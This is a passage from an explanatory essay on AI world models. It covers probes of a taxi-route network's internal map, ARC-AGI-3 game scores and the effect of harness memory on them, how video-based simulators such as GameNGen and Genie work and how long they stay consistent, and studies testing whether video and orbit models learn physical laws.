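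The network might not use a map that can be read from it, so the researchers tested this by editing the map. For a taxi one move from its destination, they removed the signal for its true corner and added the signal for another corner, from which a different turn led to the same destination. The network then chose the turn that was right for the false position in 93% of 200 trial scenes. It did so in 8% when the researchers used the signals of random corners, and never without an edit. The map also included the streets, though less clearly. When the researchers injected the signal for a corner and fed in a legal move, the signal for the correct next corner grew most for 76.6% of the streets tested.

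The network also had an internal direction that encodes the bearing of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. Removing it left the turns legal, but the taxi could hardly reach distant places, so making legal turns and heading toward the destination were separate abilities in this network.

The routes looked incoherent because the network stores several thousand corners in a small part of its internal space, so their signals overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong corner can become the most active one, and the network outputs a turn that is legal there but illegal where the taxi is. This happens mainly on rides that have lasted at least 60 moves and are at least 20 moves from the goal. Such states made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the sampled rides used to reconstruct the map. Forced detours also lead to such states.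 The low compression score had the same cause. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network located both taxis at the correct shared corner.

Strengthening the network's signal for the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Success under forced detours rose only from 63% to 72%. Either the intervention was crude, or errors in tracking position were not the network's only problem.

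A critic of language models may fairly call a model inadequate if it gets lost on taxi rides despite containing a perfect map. But that model might need only more training data from long, awkward rides, whereas a model without a map might need a new design.

The same defence does not work for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could locate the taxi reliably at only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, although both networks represented direction. Othello networks likewise learned less about the board from championship games than from synthetic ones. Skilled behaviour rarely shows what happens after a bad move, so a learner can imitate it without learning the rest of the map or board.

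This may be a better version of LeCun's point about data than the comparison with a child's eyesight. Most text records what people did on purpose, so it resembles shortest paths more than random walks. Laboratories now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted according to how well it scores, and this exposes the model to its own mistakes. It is hard to tell from the taxi study whether this gives current models a better map, because the networks in that study learned only Manhattan. Later work on the same benchmark has also used small networks. For example, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trains a 12-layer transformer on the shortest paths.

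One result in Beckmann and colleagues' comparison favours LeCun's general outlook. A small network trained to predict both the next turn and its own next latent state encoded the streets better than one trained on turns alone, with 94.8% of next corners recovered against 81.9%. The first network was still a transformer trained on sequences, so the gain came from changing the training objective and did not require a different architecture.

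### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

In an environment that nobody has described, a system can't rely on a stored model, such as a map of Manhattan, and has to build one as it acts. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well current language models do this with 135 turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid, takes an action and sees what changes. It has to work out what each control does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved every game.

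The score depends on economy as well as success. For each completed level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. At launch, the human figure was that of the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs twice as many actions earns 0.25 for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 0.01. ARC Prize planned to stop a system at five times the human count, which would make 0.04 the least that any completed level could earn. An average below 1% would then mean that a system completed very few levels, and could not come from slow success at most of them. Full marks are also well above ordinary human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

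At first, language models could barely play. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In April, ARC Prize revised its paper and put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The top scores then rose quickly.

| When | Model | Score on ARC Prize's standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
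| Before late July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

How the systems played matters more here than their total scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes notes in which Astra recorded the state of a game in a shorthand it had invented. In one game, the notes listed which position on the screen rotated one mechanism and which lengthened another, followed by an ordered plan of extensions and retractions. In a separate trial, where Astra could also write and run code, it wrote a program to search for routes through a maze with guards. It added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it then observed. The result was a world model in the plainest sense, a transition model that someone could extract and run, and a language model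 wrote it after encountering the game.

It is unclear how general the ability is. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. ARC Prize credits the gain to stronger logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

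Practice on a genre of games would make the scores weaker evidence of how well a player handles wholly new worlds. The scores would still reflect more than recall, because the player has to work out the rules of each game. People who play a lot of puzzle games have the same advantage.

### Why 99.9% is not a like-for-like gain

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. The lower score came from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

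The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. This comparison mixes an improvement in the model with an improvement in its memory. On equal terms, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large rise in a short time.

Memory alone can raise a model's score substantially. OpenAI found in July that the official software discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. In OpenAI's own test, keeping the reasoning and summarising old history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting ARC Prize lists as no reasoning effort, well above its best result on the standard harness. The Next Web adds that Opus 5 went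 from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Some of what looks like a new ability in September was therefore within reach of earlier models.

Whether the higher figure is cheating depends on what the software contributes. At launch, Opus 4.6 with a handcrafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they did not, so the knowledge came from them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as ruling out software made for the benchmark but accepting general-purpose settings that all of a company's customers can use. The Provider Adapter appears to meet that standard.

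The higher figure may be more relevant to premise 2, because the premise concerns language-based systems and memory is part of a system. The results on partial observation already showed that a capable agent needs memory. A player that loses its reasoning after every move has to infer the rules again each time, so its failures are weak evidence of whether it could learn them. However, only the scores on the common harness are suitable for measuring progress from one model to the next.

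### How LeCun could reply

LeCun did not soften his view after these results. On 16 September 2026, about two weeks after ARC Prize published Astra's scores, he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His reason, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), is that they do not understand the physical world. Dina reports that in July he had granted that they handle sequences of symbols well. Together, these remarks suggest he could answer ARC-AGI-3 by saying that its games are sequences of symbols.

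That is an accurate description of the games. The model receives each frame as text, an action has the same effect every time, and nothing moves between turns. ARC Prize stresses that the mechanics are deterministic and the goals closed-ended, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Someone drying a wet glass, by contrast, has to adjust their grip continuously, by amounts that no grid records, and a small early error can break the glass a second later. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore almost no evidence of how well a model handles contact, force or continuous motion.

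This reply, however, narrows LeCun's general complaint that language models cannot foresee the consequences of their actions. In these games Astra did foresee them. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, which is hard to do by trial and error. LeCun can keep the complaint only by restricting it to the physical world, yet he calls the focus on real spaces a distraction. The personnel systems and legal documents he mentions instead are symbolic, and language models now look strongest with symbols. These domains are harder than the games in one respect, because they involve people whose intentions are not visible on a screen, and he could base his complaint on that. But it would then be a claim about other minds, and he would need evidence for it beyond the missing physics.

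Astra kept what it worked out in its notes, and its network stayed the same, so he might say instead that it never acquired a model. I don't think the network has to change, since a person who works out the rules of a game on paper has still worked them out. The objection does raise the question of whether the lesson lasts beyond the session, which is a separate hurdle from foresight.

A debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, also covered by The Decoder, had reached much the same point. Brown cited models' ability to solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and saw no sign that improvement was levelling off. LeCun answered that the models lack a fundamental understanding of physical reality. Each can accept the other's evidence, because a model can be good at mathematics and still be clumsy with physical objects such as a glass.

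So premise 2 is no longer convincing as a general claim, because language-based systems can learn the rules of a new, well-defined world by acting in it, and use them to plan. The physical version of the premise is still plausible, though neither the taxi rides nor the puzzle games tested it. If it holds, learned simulators are needed for less than the original argument claimed. They would have to supply the knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how a push changes an object's speed, and a simulator trained on video must learn this from recordings that don't show forces.

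## How learned simulators work and how long they stay consistent

Premise 3 is that learned simulators can supply the physical knowledge that people seldom write down. To do so, a simulator must correctly predict the results of actions and keep a scene consistent long enough for an agent to finish a task in it. Consistency is easier to measure than physical accuracy, and it depends closely on how the simulator works.

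### Producing one frame

GameNGen, a neural network that imitates the shooting game DOOM, is narrower than Genie but has the clearest published description. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) built it and described it in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*. A person plays with the usual keys, but no game program is running. The network generates each frame from the previous frames and the player's key presses.

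An encoder first compresses the recent frames. A padded GameNGen frame has 320 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 245,760 numbers. The encoder replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with four numbers, leaving a latent state of 5,120 numbers. The network receives the last 64 compressed frames and the last 64 actions.

To predict the next latent frame, the network starts from random noise of the same size and removes the noise in four passes, using the earlier frames and actions to estimate what the frame should contain. This is diffusion, the method behind most image generators. Different starting noise can lead to a different next frame, so the network represents a probability distribution over what happens next, as a transition model should. A decoder turns the latent frame into a picture for the player. The new latent frame then replaces the oldest of the 64 that the network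 uses for its next prediction. Each pass takes 10 milliseconds, as does the decoding, so each frame takes 50 milliseconds and the network runs at 20 frames a second.

A film generator can work on all the frames of a clip together to make the beginning fit the end, but a simulator can't, because later frames depend on keys the user hasn't pressed yet. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the research on Google DeepMind's Genie, says this makes Genie more of a language model than a classic video model.

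GameNGen was trained on real frames from the game, but during play its own output is fed back in as input, and those frames contain small flaws. This distribution shift gets worse with every step. When Valevski and colleagues simulated a player standing still, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, or little more than a second. They fixed this by adding varying amounts of random noise to the past frames during training and giving the network the noise level along with them. The network learned to correct flawed frames, and the same scene no longer deteriorated.

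The training data came from a program that learned to play DOOM by trial and error. The researchers kept recordings from its entire training, including the random key presses at the start, because they wanted varied situations more than high scores. This was probably a good choice, since the Manhattan taxi networks learned the map best from random walks.

Ten people watched short clips of the simulation beside clips of the real game. They picked out the real game 58% of the time when the clips lasted 1.6 seconds and 60% when they lasted 3.2 seconds. For three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they did no better than chance. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says human evaluators could not distinguish the simulation from the game, and suggests that such simulation may emerge from training at sufficient scale. Valevski and colleagues are more cautious, because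 they could often spot the simulation within a few seconds by knowing its weaknesses. Viewers of a three-second clip also can't tell whether a door the player opened a minute earlier is still open.

### Learning controls from video that doesn't record them

GameNGen's developers knew which key was pressed at each frame because their own program had pressed it. Internet videos rarely have such labels. In Speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, Parker-Holder describes this as the big challenge behind the first Genie.

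*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) learns a set of controls from video alone. During training, an encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes. A decoder receives only the earlier frames and the code, and has to reconstruct the next frame. Each code carries only three bits, far too little to describe a picture, so training favours codes for the most important change that the earlier frames don't already reveal. In a platform game, that will often be whether the character ran or jumped.

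A separate dynamics model learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The encoder is not needed after training. A player supplies an opening image, picks a number from 0 to 7, sees the next frame and picks again. Nobody knows beforehand what each number does, but Bruce and colleagues found that its effect was consistent across scenes, and they compare learning the numbers to learning the buttons on a new controller.

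The main model had 11 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games, at only 160 by 90 pixels and ten frames a second. It worked with sequences of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds. Another model, trained on videos of robot arms without using the recorded motor commands, learned how objects such as bags of crisps deform. A test of control compared generated frames with real ones, first using codes inferred from the real video and then using random codes. A large drop in similarity meant that the codes affected the prediction.

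Learning actions this way can make a simulator overlook failed attempts. Suppose the two-room robot's door sticks one time in ten, and a failed attempt to cross looks exactly like staying put. Because the encoder sees the next frame, it will assign one code to changing rooms and another to remaining. A simulator built on these codes will then predict that the first always succeeds. Because the code describes what happened, it leaves out the chance of failure, which a robot needs to know before it tries to cross. If the video showed the robot straining against the door, the network could in principle distinguish a failed attempt from staying put.

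Eight codes are also too few to capture how hard someone pushes the glass on the table, since a gentle push and a harder one could easily share a code. A larger set would help but would be harder for a person to use, which is one reason Bruce and colleagues kept the number small.

### Remembering a scene or storing it

Neither GameNGen nor Genie keeps a floor plan or a list of objects, so once something leaves the screen, the network can recover it only from recent frames. Simon Willison (2024) saw this problem in Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft by the companies Decart and Etched. Whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the simulator lost his previous surroundings and generated a new world, because a few frames of blue sky, for example, are compatible with almost any landscape.

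GameNGen can look back only 3.2 seconds, but Valevski and colleagues report that much of the game's state lasts far longer. This is probably partly because DOOM displays the player's health and ammunition at the bottom of the screen, so the model can copy these numbers from one frame to the next, which it can't do for a monster hidden behind a closed door.

A longer memory requires more computation. One minute at 24 frames a second is 1,440 frames, over 22 times the 64 that GameNGen remembers. An ordinary transformer compares every piece of the video with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the work. The first Genie mostly avoids this by alternating between comparing patches within a single frame and comparing the same patch across time, so the main part of its computation grows only in proportion to the number of frames. Valevski and colleagues found that going from one past frame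 to two improved GameNGen's pictures a lot, but further increases helped less and less. They concluded that much longer memories would probably need a different architecture or training method.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, has a visual memory of about a minute. In their example, the trees to the left of a ruined temple look the same each time the camera returns to them over 40 seconds. They call this consistency emergent because it arises without an explicit 3D representation of the scene.

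World Labs' Marble instead builds and stores a 3D scene. Gaussian splatting, a common way to store such a scene, represents it as a large cloud of soft, coloured blobs, each with a position, a shape and a degree of transparency. A program can then draw the view from any point. A visit can last all day, and a tree can't vanish while the visitor looks elsewhere, because its position is in the file.

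The disadvantage is that nothing in a stored scene moves by itself. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) contrasts Genie 3 with "static 3D snapshots" for this reason. A user can walk around a stored kitchen and see how each step changes the view, but knocking a glass off the table requires a physics engine and the weight and stiffness of everything involved. Without these, Marble's scenes stay consistent but can be used to predict very little. The approaches could be combined, with a stored layout for walls and furniture and a learned simulator for whatever moves.

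### Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball et al., 2024) extended the method from 2D platform games to 3D scenes that a person or program controls with keyboard and mouse. The network had to learn, for example, that an arrow key should move the robot and not the trees or clouds. Only a reduced version with lower image quality ran in real time. The failures DeepMind published included a ghost that appeared in a garden while the player did nothing, and a character that did parkour instead of snowboarding.

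According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*, Genie 3 doubled Genie 2's resolution from 360p to 720p. It ran at 24 frames a second. Each key press travels over the network to a cluster of Google's chips, which sends back a frame. Users could also type in events, such as a change of weather. In May 2026, Google began letting users start from a Street View image of a place in the United States.

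Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. Users can type changes while they explore, move the camera by description and talk with characters. The model also generates sound along with the picture. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* calls the system the company's most realistic world model yet, but gives no resolution or frame rate to compare with Genie 3's.

Control has improved less than the demonstrations suggest. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged that the agent in Genie 3 has a limited range of actions and does not necessarily perform the events that users type. In DeepMind's recordings of Genie 4, keyboard and mouse still handle navigation and the camera, while text controls the rest. A user can type that a glass falls off the table, but an agent learning how hard it can safely push the glass needs a control for the push.

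Reports of how long these worlds last disagree, mainly because they measure different things.

| Date | System | Duration | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Genie 2 | Up to 1 minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds | Consistent scene |
| August 2025 | Genie 3 | About 1 minute | Visual memory |
| August 2025 | Genie 3 | A few minutes | Continuous interaction |
| January 2026 | Genie 3 in the public tool | 60 seconds | Product limit |
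| October 2026 | Genie 4 at its announcement | Up to 2 minutes | Consistent scene |
| November 2026 | Genie 4 as released | About 1 minute | Continuous control |
| November 2026 | Genie 3 in the public tool | Up to 3 minutes | Product limit |

Visual memory is how far back the model can look. A session can outlast it. A game of GameNGen, for example, lasts minutes on a memory of three seconds. But anything that has been out of view for longer than the memory may look different when it comes back into view. A product limit is only the point at which the company ends the session. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* announced an increase in Genie 3's limit from 60 seconds to three minutes. Three minutes is about what DeepMind had claimed for the model 15 months earlier, so the original limit may have had more to do with the cost of running the model than with its abilities, though Google may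 also have improved the model in the meantime.

Some estimates of how long learned simulators stay consistent do conflict. DeepMind said at the launch of Genie 3 that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. TechSpot, covering a Google talk at the Game Developers Conference, reported that they last around a minute before the scene quickly breaks down. The two figures could reflect different standards of consistency, since a landscape can keep looking like a landscape long after its details have changed.

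The figures for Genie 4 are harder to reconcile. The Indian Express reported a consistent scene for up to two minutes, "double its predecessor's limit", which is true only if Genie 3's limit was one minute. Before the release, DeepMind's page listed a few minutes of interaction. Mynavi News, covering the release to subscribers on 18 November, gives about one minute, citing the official page. Google recommends the older Genie 3 to anyone who wants longer runs. Going by what subscribers can use, two years of work have brought much better pictures and real-time control. Duration has increased to between one and three minutes, compared with about 10 to 20 seconds in most of Genie 2's examples.

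### What Gemini does, and the faults that remain

Genie 4 also relies on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Gemini Omni anchors the look and behaviour of a scene in the real world. According to Mynavi News, Gemini 3.8 Flash acts as a guide, splitting a goal into steps, checking the generated frames to see whether each step has succeeded, and changing the plan if the scene changes or the user intervenes. La Nación's *Google DeepMind presentó Genie 4, su nuevo motor de simulación de mundos en tiempo real* describes the same models as supervisors that check whether the scene's plot and cause and effect are coherent.

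In an experiment with robots, Gemini 4 Argon broke a task into steps and passed them to Genie 4 as captions during the simulation. One demonstration showed Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, playing draughts. DeepMind considers such hybrids promising because they combine the structured reasoning of code and language models with pixel-level simulation.

This division of labour helps with long plots, because text can preserve a fact that is no longer in the visual memory. It also makes the results harder to interpret. If the caption describes a robot moving a piece, the video model will tend to show that, whether or not the robot's motors and gripper could have done it. The video may therefore leave out the failed attempts that someone training a robot needs to see. And insofar as Gemini determines what happens next, the knowledge of consequences comes from a language-based system,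 which is inadequate according to premise 2.

DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and objects can shift or disappear, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around. It also reports that interactions among several independent characters are unreliable, real places are not reproduced exactly, text is often legible only if the opening description includes it, and sound is sometimes inaccurate. Google also lists delays in camera control and intricate physical interactions. The list of limitations for Genie 3 already included other agents, real places, legible text and short sessions, so these four problems have persisted into the next generation.

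### How small errors add up

A short calculation shows why it is hard for a simulator to stay consistent for long. Suppose an agent follows the same policy in the real world and in a simulator, and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent is doing. We want to know how far the simulator's estimate of the total reward over H steps can be from the true total.

Let e be the largest error in any single prediction, measured by total variation. Total variation is the largest difference, across all events, between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world. If the door in the two-room flat sticks 10% of the time and the simulator predicts 12%, the total variation error for that step is 0.02.

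With an error of e, one can pair the random outcomes of the simulator and the world so that they differ at most a fraction e of the time. Starting together, the two have therefore parted after t steps with a probability of at most te. As long as they agree, their rewards are the same, and once they have parted, their rewards differ by at most 1 at each step. Adding up the possible differences gives

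error in total reward ≤ e(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) ≤ eH²/2

With e = 0.001, the error over 100 steps is at most about 5 out of a possible 100. Over 1,000 steps, which take only 42 seconds at 24 frames a second, it is at most about 500 out of 1,000. After 2,000 steps, or 83 seconds, the bound equals the largest possible total reward, so it no longer limits the error.

The glass falling off the table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, or nine frames, so the bound is below half a percent of the maximum reward. But half an hour of cooking takes 43,200 frames, and to keep the bound at 5%, e would have to be about one in 432,000.

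This worst-case bound is somewhat loose. Using the exact chance that the runs still agree, (1 − e)^t, which is LeCun's formula again, lowers the figure for 1,000 steps from 500 to about 368. More importantly, the bound assumes that any departure loses a full point at every later step, although most departures are harmless. In GameNGen, the simulated player soon moves slightly faster or slower than the real one, so the frames stop matching after a few steps, but the game on the screen remains similar. If e counted every wrong pixel, it would be close to 1 for any video simulator. It is informative only if it measures errors in things that affect the task, such as whether the door is open.

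Many errors also correct themselves. A ball that rolls into a bowl settles at the bottom even if the simulator got its path slightly wrong. Other errors grow, as when a simulator makes a tiny mistake about a pencil balanced on its tip. Suppose a run that has gone wrong has a 2% chance at each step of matching the real situation again. The error over 1,000 steps then falls from 500 to about 45, and for longer runs it grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square.

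Training a simulator on its own output aims at this kind of recovery. During training, the model generates several frames in a row and learns to continue sensibly from frames that contain its own errors. GameNGen's added noise is a substitute that needs less compute. Both methods work better for picture quality than for keeping facts right. A simulator trained in either way can sharpen a smeared corridor, but it can't restore a door it has wrongly closed, because a closed door looks normal. Training on generated frames is also difficult because once the simulation has departed from the recording, the recorded next frame may no longer be the right target.

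Limited memory can raise e itself. If a user puts a key in one of ten identical drawers, walks away and comes back after the simulator's memory has run out, the simulator can only guess which drawer holds the key. The error for the step in which the user opens a drawer may therefore be as high as 0.9, however accurate the other steps are. Since e is the largest error at any step, the bound becomes useless, and more training on sharp pictures won't help. A stored scene would keep the drawers in place, but it would solve the problem completely only if it also recorded what the user put in them.

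Outside checks can shorten the stretch over which errors grow. If a perfect checker corrected the simulation every 100 steps, a run of 1,000 steps would have ten stretches with an error of at most 5 each, for a total of at most 50 instead of 500. Gemini is a much weaker checker. It can detect that a chair has disappeared, but not that a real glass would have slid three centimetres further. A robot at work has the best checker available, because it can observe the real kitchen every few seconds and restart its simulation from there. A robot that trains entirely inside the simulator never gets that correction.

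The bound depends on the number of predictions rather than the length of time simulated, so predicting less often also reduces it. A simulator that predicted the state of a kitchen once a second would need 60 predictions for a minute, whereas Genie 3 needs 1,440. By this measure, it would be the better of the two as long as each of its predictions was less than 24 times as likely to go wrong as one of Genie 3's.

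## Have video-trained simulators learned physical laws?

A simulator can keep a scene consistent for a minute and still get the motion in it wrong. How often this happens depends on what the network has learned from its training videos. It may have learned a law, a rule that gives the right answer for any values of the quantities in it, or it may match each new scene to the most similar one in its training data and continue in the same way. Both methods give nearly the same predictions for familiar scenes, but their predictions can differ widely for unfamiliar ones.

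### A ball faster than any in the training data

A ball that rolls without friction keeps its speed. Suppose a network has trained only on videos of balls moving at 1 to 4 metres per second, and then receives the opening frames of a video in which a ball moves at 6 metres per second. If the network has learned the law, the ball in its generated video will roll 12 metres in two seconds, but if it copies the nearest training example, the ball will slow to 4 metres per second at once and cover only 8 metres.

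A test at 2.5 metres per second would reveal very little. If the training speeds are 0.01 metres per second apart, the nearest case is never off by more than 0.005 metres per second. A hundred times as many examples would cut that to 0.00005, which could be mistaken for progress towards the law. But the error for the fast ball would stay at 2 metres per second, because none of the new examples is faster than 4. A test of whether a network has learned a law therefore has to go beyond the range of the training data.

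In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators discover physical laws in simulated two-dimensional worlds. OpenAI had described scaling up such models as a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. The researchers wrote a program that moves plain shapes exactly as mechanics requires, so they could make as many videos as they wanted and knew the correct motion in each. In one world a ball moves at constant speed, in another two balls collide without losing energy, and in a third a ball follows a parabola. They trained diffusion models on these videos, gave the models the first three frames of new ones, and measured the balls' speeds in the generated videos.

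Within the training range, more data and larger networks both helped. According to the study's project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, the velocity error for constant motion fell from 0.022, for a small network trained on 30,000 videos, to 0.012, for a larger one trained on 3 million. The simulator's own videos, measured the same way, have an error of 0.010, so there was almost no room for further improvement. Outside the training range the models failed, and scaling up did not help. A still larger network, trained on the same 3 million videos of constant motion, did no better outside the range.

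The failures seem to come from imitating training examples. A network trained on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4 tended to speed up a slower ball. When the researchers added mirrored videos, so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball would sometimes reverse just after the opening frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network's closest match was a mirrored video. A faster ball moving in the original direction would have been closer in velocity, so the match must have depended on something else.

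To find out which features networks use to match new cases to training examples, researchers trained them on two combinations of features and tested them on the other two. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network that received a blue ball turned it into a blue square. After training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, it made a slow blue ball move much faster. Colour had the most influence on the match, followed by size, velocity and shape. This order is a problem for a simulator because colour has no effect on how a ball rolls.

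The networks could also blend neighbouring cases, so "remembered case" is still too crude a description. They correctly filled small gaps in the range of training speeds, and for collisions they handled even large gaps if the training data surrounded them. They also recombined familiar parts. In a more complex world, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object. The researchers held back ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human judges found 67% of the videos of held-back combinations abnormal when the training data included 6 combinations, 18% when it included 30, and 10% when it included 60. For a smaller network trained on the same 60, they found 24% abnormal.

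The recombination result may matter more for a household robot, because a new kitchen mostly contains familiar things in a new arrangement. The out-of-range test is also rather harsh. If every ball in the training data moves at between 1 and 4 metres per second, a world with a speed limit of 4 fits the data as well as the law of inertia does. Kang and colleagues concede that such failures are understandable, as scientists needed centuries to formulate Newton's laws. Internet video covers a far wider range of speeds, but even when the range for each factor is wide, a new scene can fall outside at least one of them. If ten factors matter and each has an independent 90% chance of being within the recorded range, all ten are within range only about 35% of the time.

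### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network might also predict well for the wrong reasons. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, but could not explain those shapes. Isaac Newton's laws explained them, and also applied to problems unrelated to planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. The network learned from coordinates instead of video, so it did not have to recognise objects in pictures.

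The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines how the network generalises from a few examples. Under Newton's laws, a solar system's future is determined by its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers invented a quantity that depends only on the state, then briefly trained the network on a small set of examples to predict that quantity for other orbits. A network that relies on the state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states and usually different predictions for orbits in different ones.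 The researchers repeated this with 100 invented quantities and compared the predictions with those of a reference model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for very similar ones.

They also asked for a quantity that physicists care about, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. For masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, Newton's law is

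F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in a larger sample of 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula in each of five samples. One was

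F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

The inner cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the outer one lies between 0.54 and 1, and the force varies by at most a factor of about 1.9. Under Newton's law, moving a planet ten times as far from its sun reduces the force to a hundredth. When the researchers used the same method on the reference model, they recovered the correct law every time.

Three of the five formulas leave out distance entirely, although the network could work it out from the coordinates. Some of the errors about mass could be due to the data, because the positions reveal little about a planet's mass, and therefore about the force on it. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is also harder to accelerate in the same proportion, so its path barely depends on its own mass. The mass does make the sun wobble slightly, but even Jupiter shifts our sun by only about 0.005 times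 the distance from the Earth to the sun, and the network received positions on a grid with a spacing of 0.014 times that distance.

The probe may also miss knowledge that a network contains but doesn't use. Beckmann and colleagues found a map inside a taxi network whose routes had looked incoherent, and a search inside the orbit network might likewise find Newton's quantities. But if the network can't use them when it learns a related task, they are of little practical value to an agent.

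The choice of network also matters. Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. The data therefore contain enough information to recover the law, but the design of an ordinary transformer doesn't particularly favor the simple law over a collection of rules that predict just as well. Engineers can build known laws into a simulator of kitchens or roads, but they can't build in the unknown laws that a system is supposed to discover.

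The same paper suggests what networks learn instead of laws. Othello networks trained to output the whole board often made mistakes, but the boards they produced frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. The networks had retained the information required to predict the next move. A video model trained to predict frames could likewise retain whatever makes the next frame look right, which need not include the forces behind the motion.

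### What Veo 3 can do without special training

The most optimistic evidence comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Google's video generator Veo 3 an opening image and an instruction, with no extra training for any task. They generated 18,384 videos, judging the results by eye on 62 tasks, several of which concerned physics, and measuring them numerically on seven others.

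| What the video had to show | Successes in 12 videos |
|---|---|
| A mirrored ball rolling through a room | 12 |
| A glass ball rolling through a room, with the view through it upside down | 11 |
| A rock released in water | 10 |
| A silk scarf draped over a vase | 8 |
| A bottle cap released in water | 7 |
| Objects falling on Earth | 6 |
| Objects falling on the Moon | 6 |
| A burner lit under an object | 3 |

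Veo 3 therefore gets many everyday effects right at least some of the time, in scenes far more varied than Kang and colleagues' coloured shapes. The numbers are rough, since six successes in twelve are compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 79%. The researchers also judged success by watching the videos and didn't measure whether the objects accelerated correctly.

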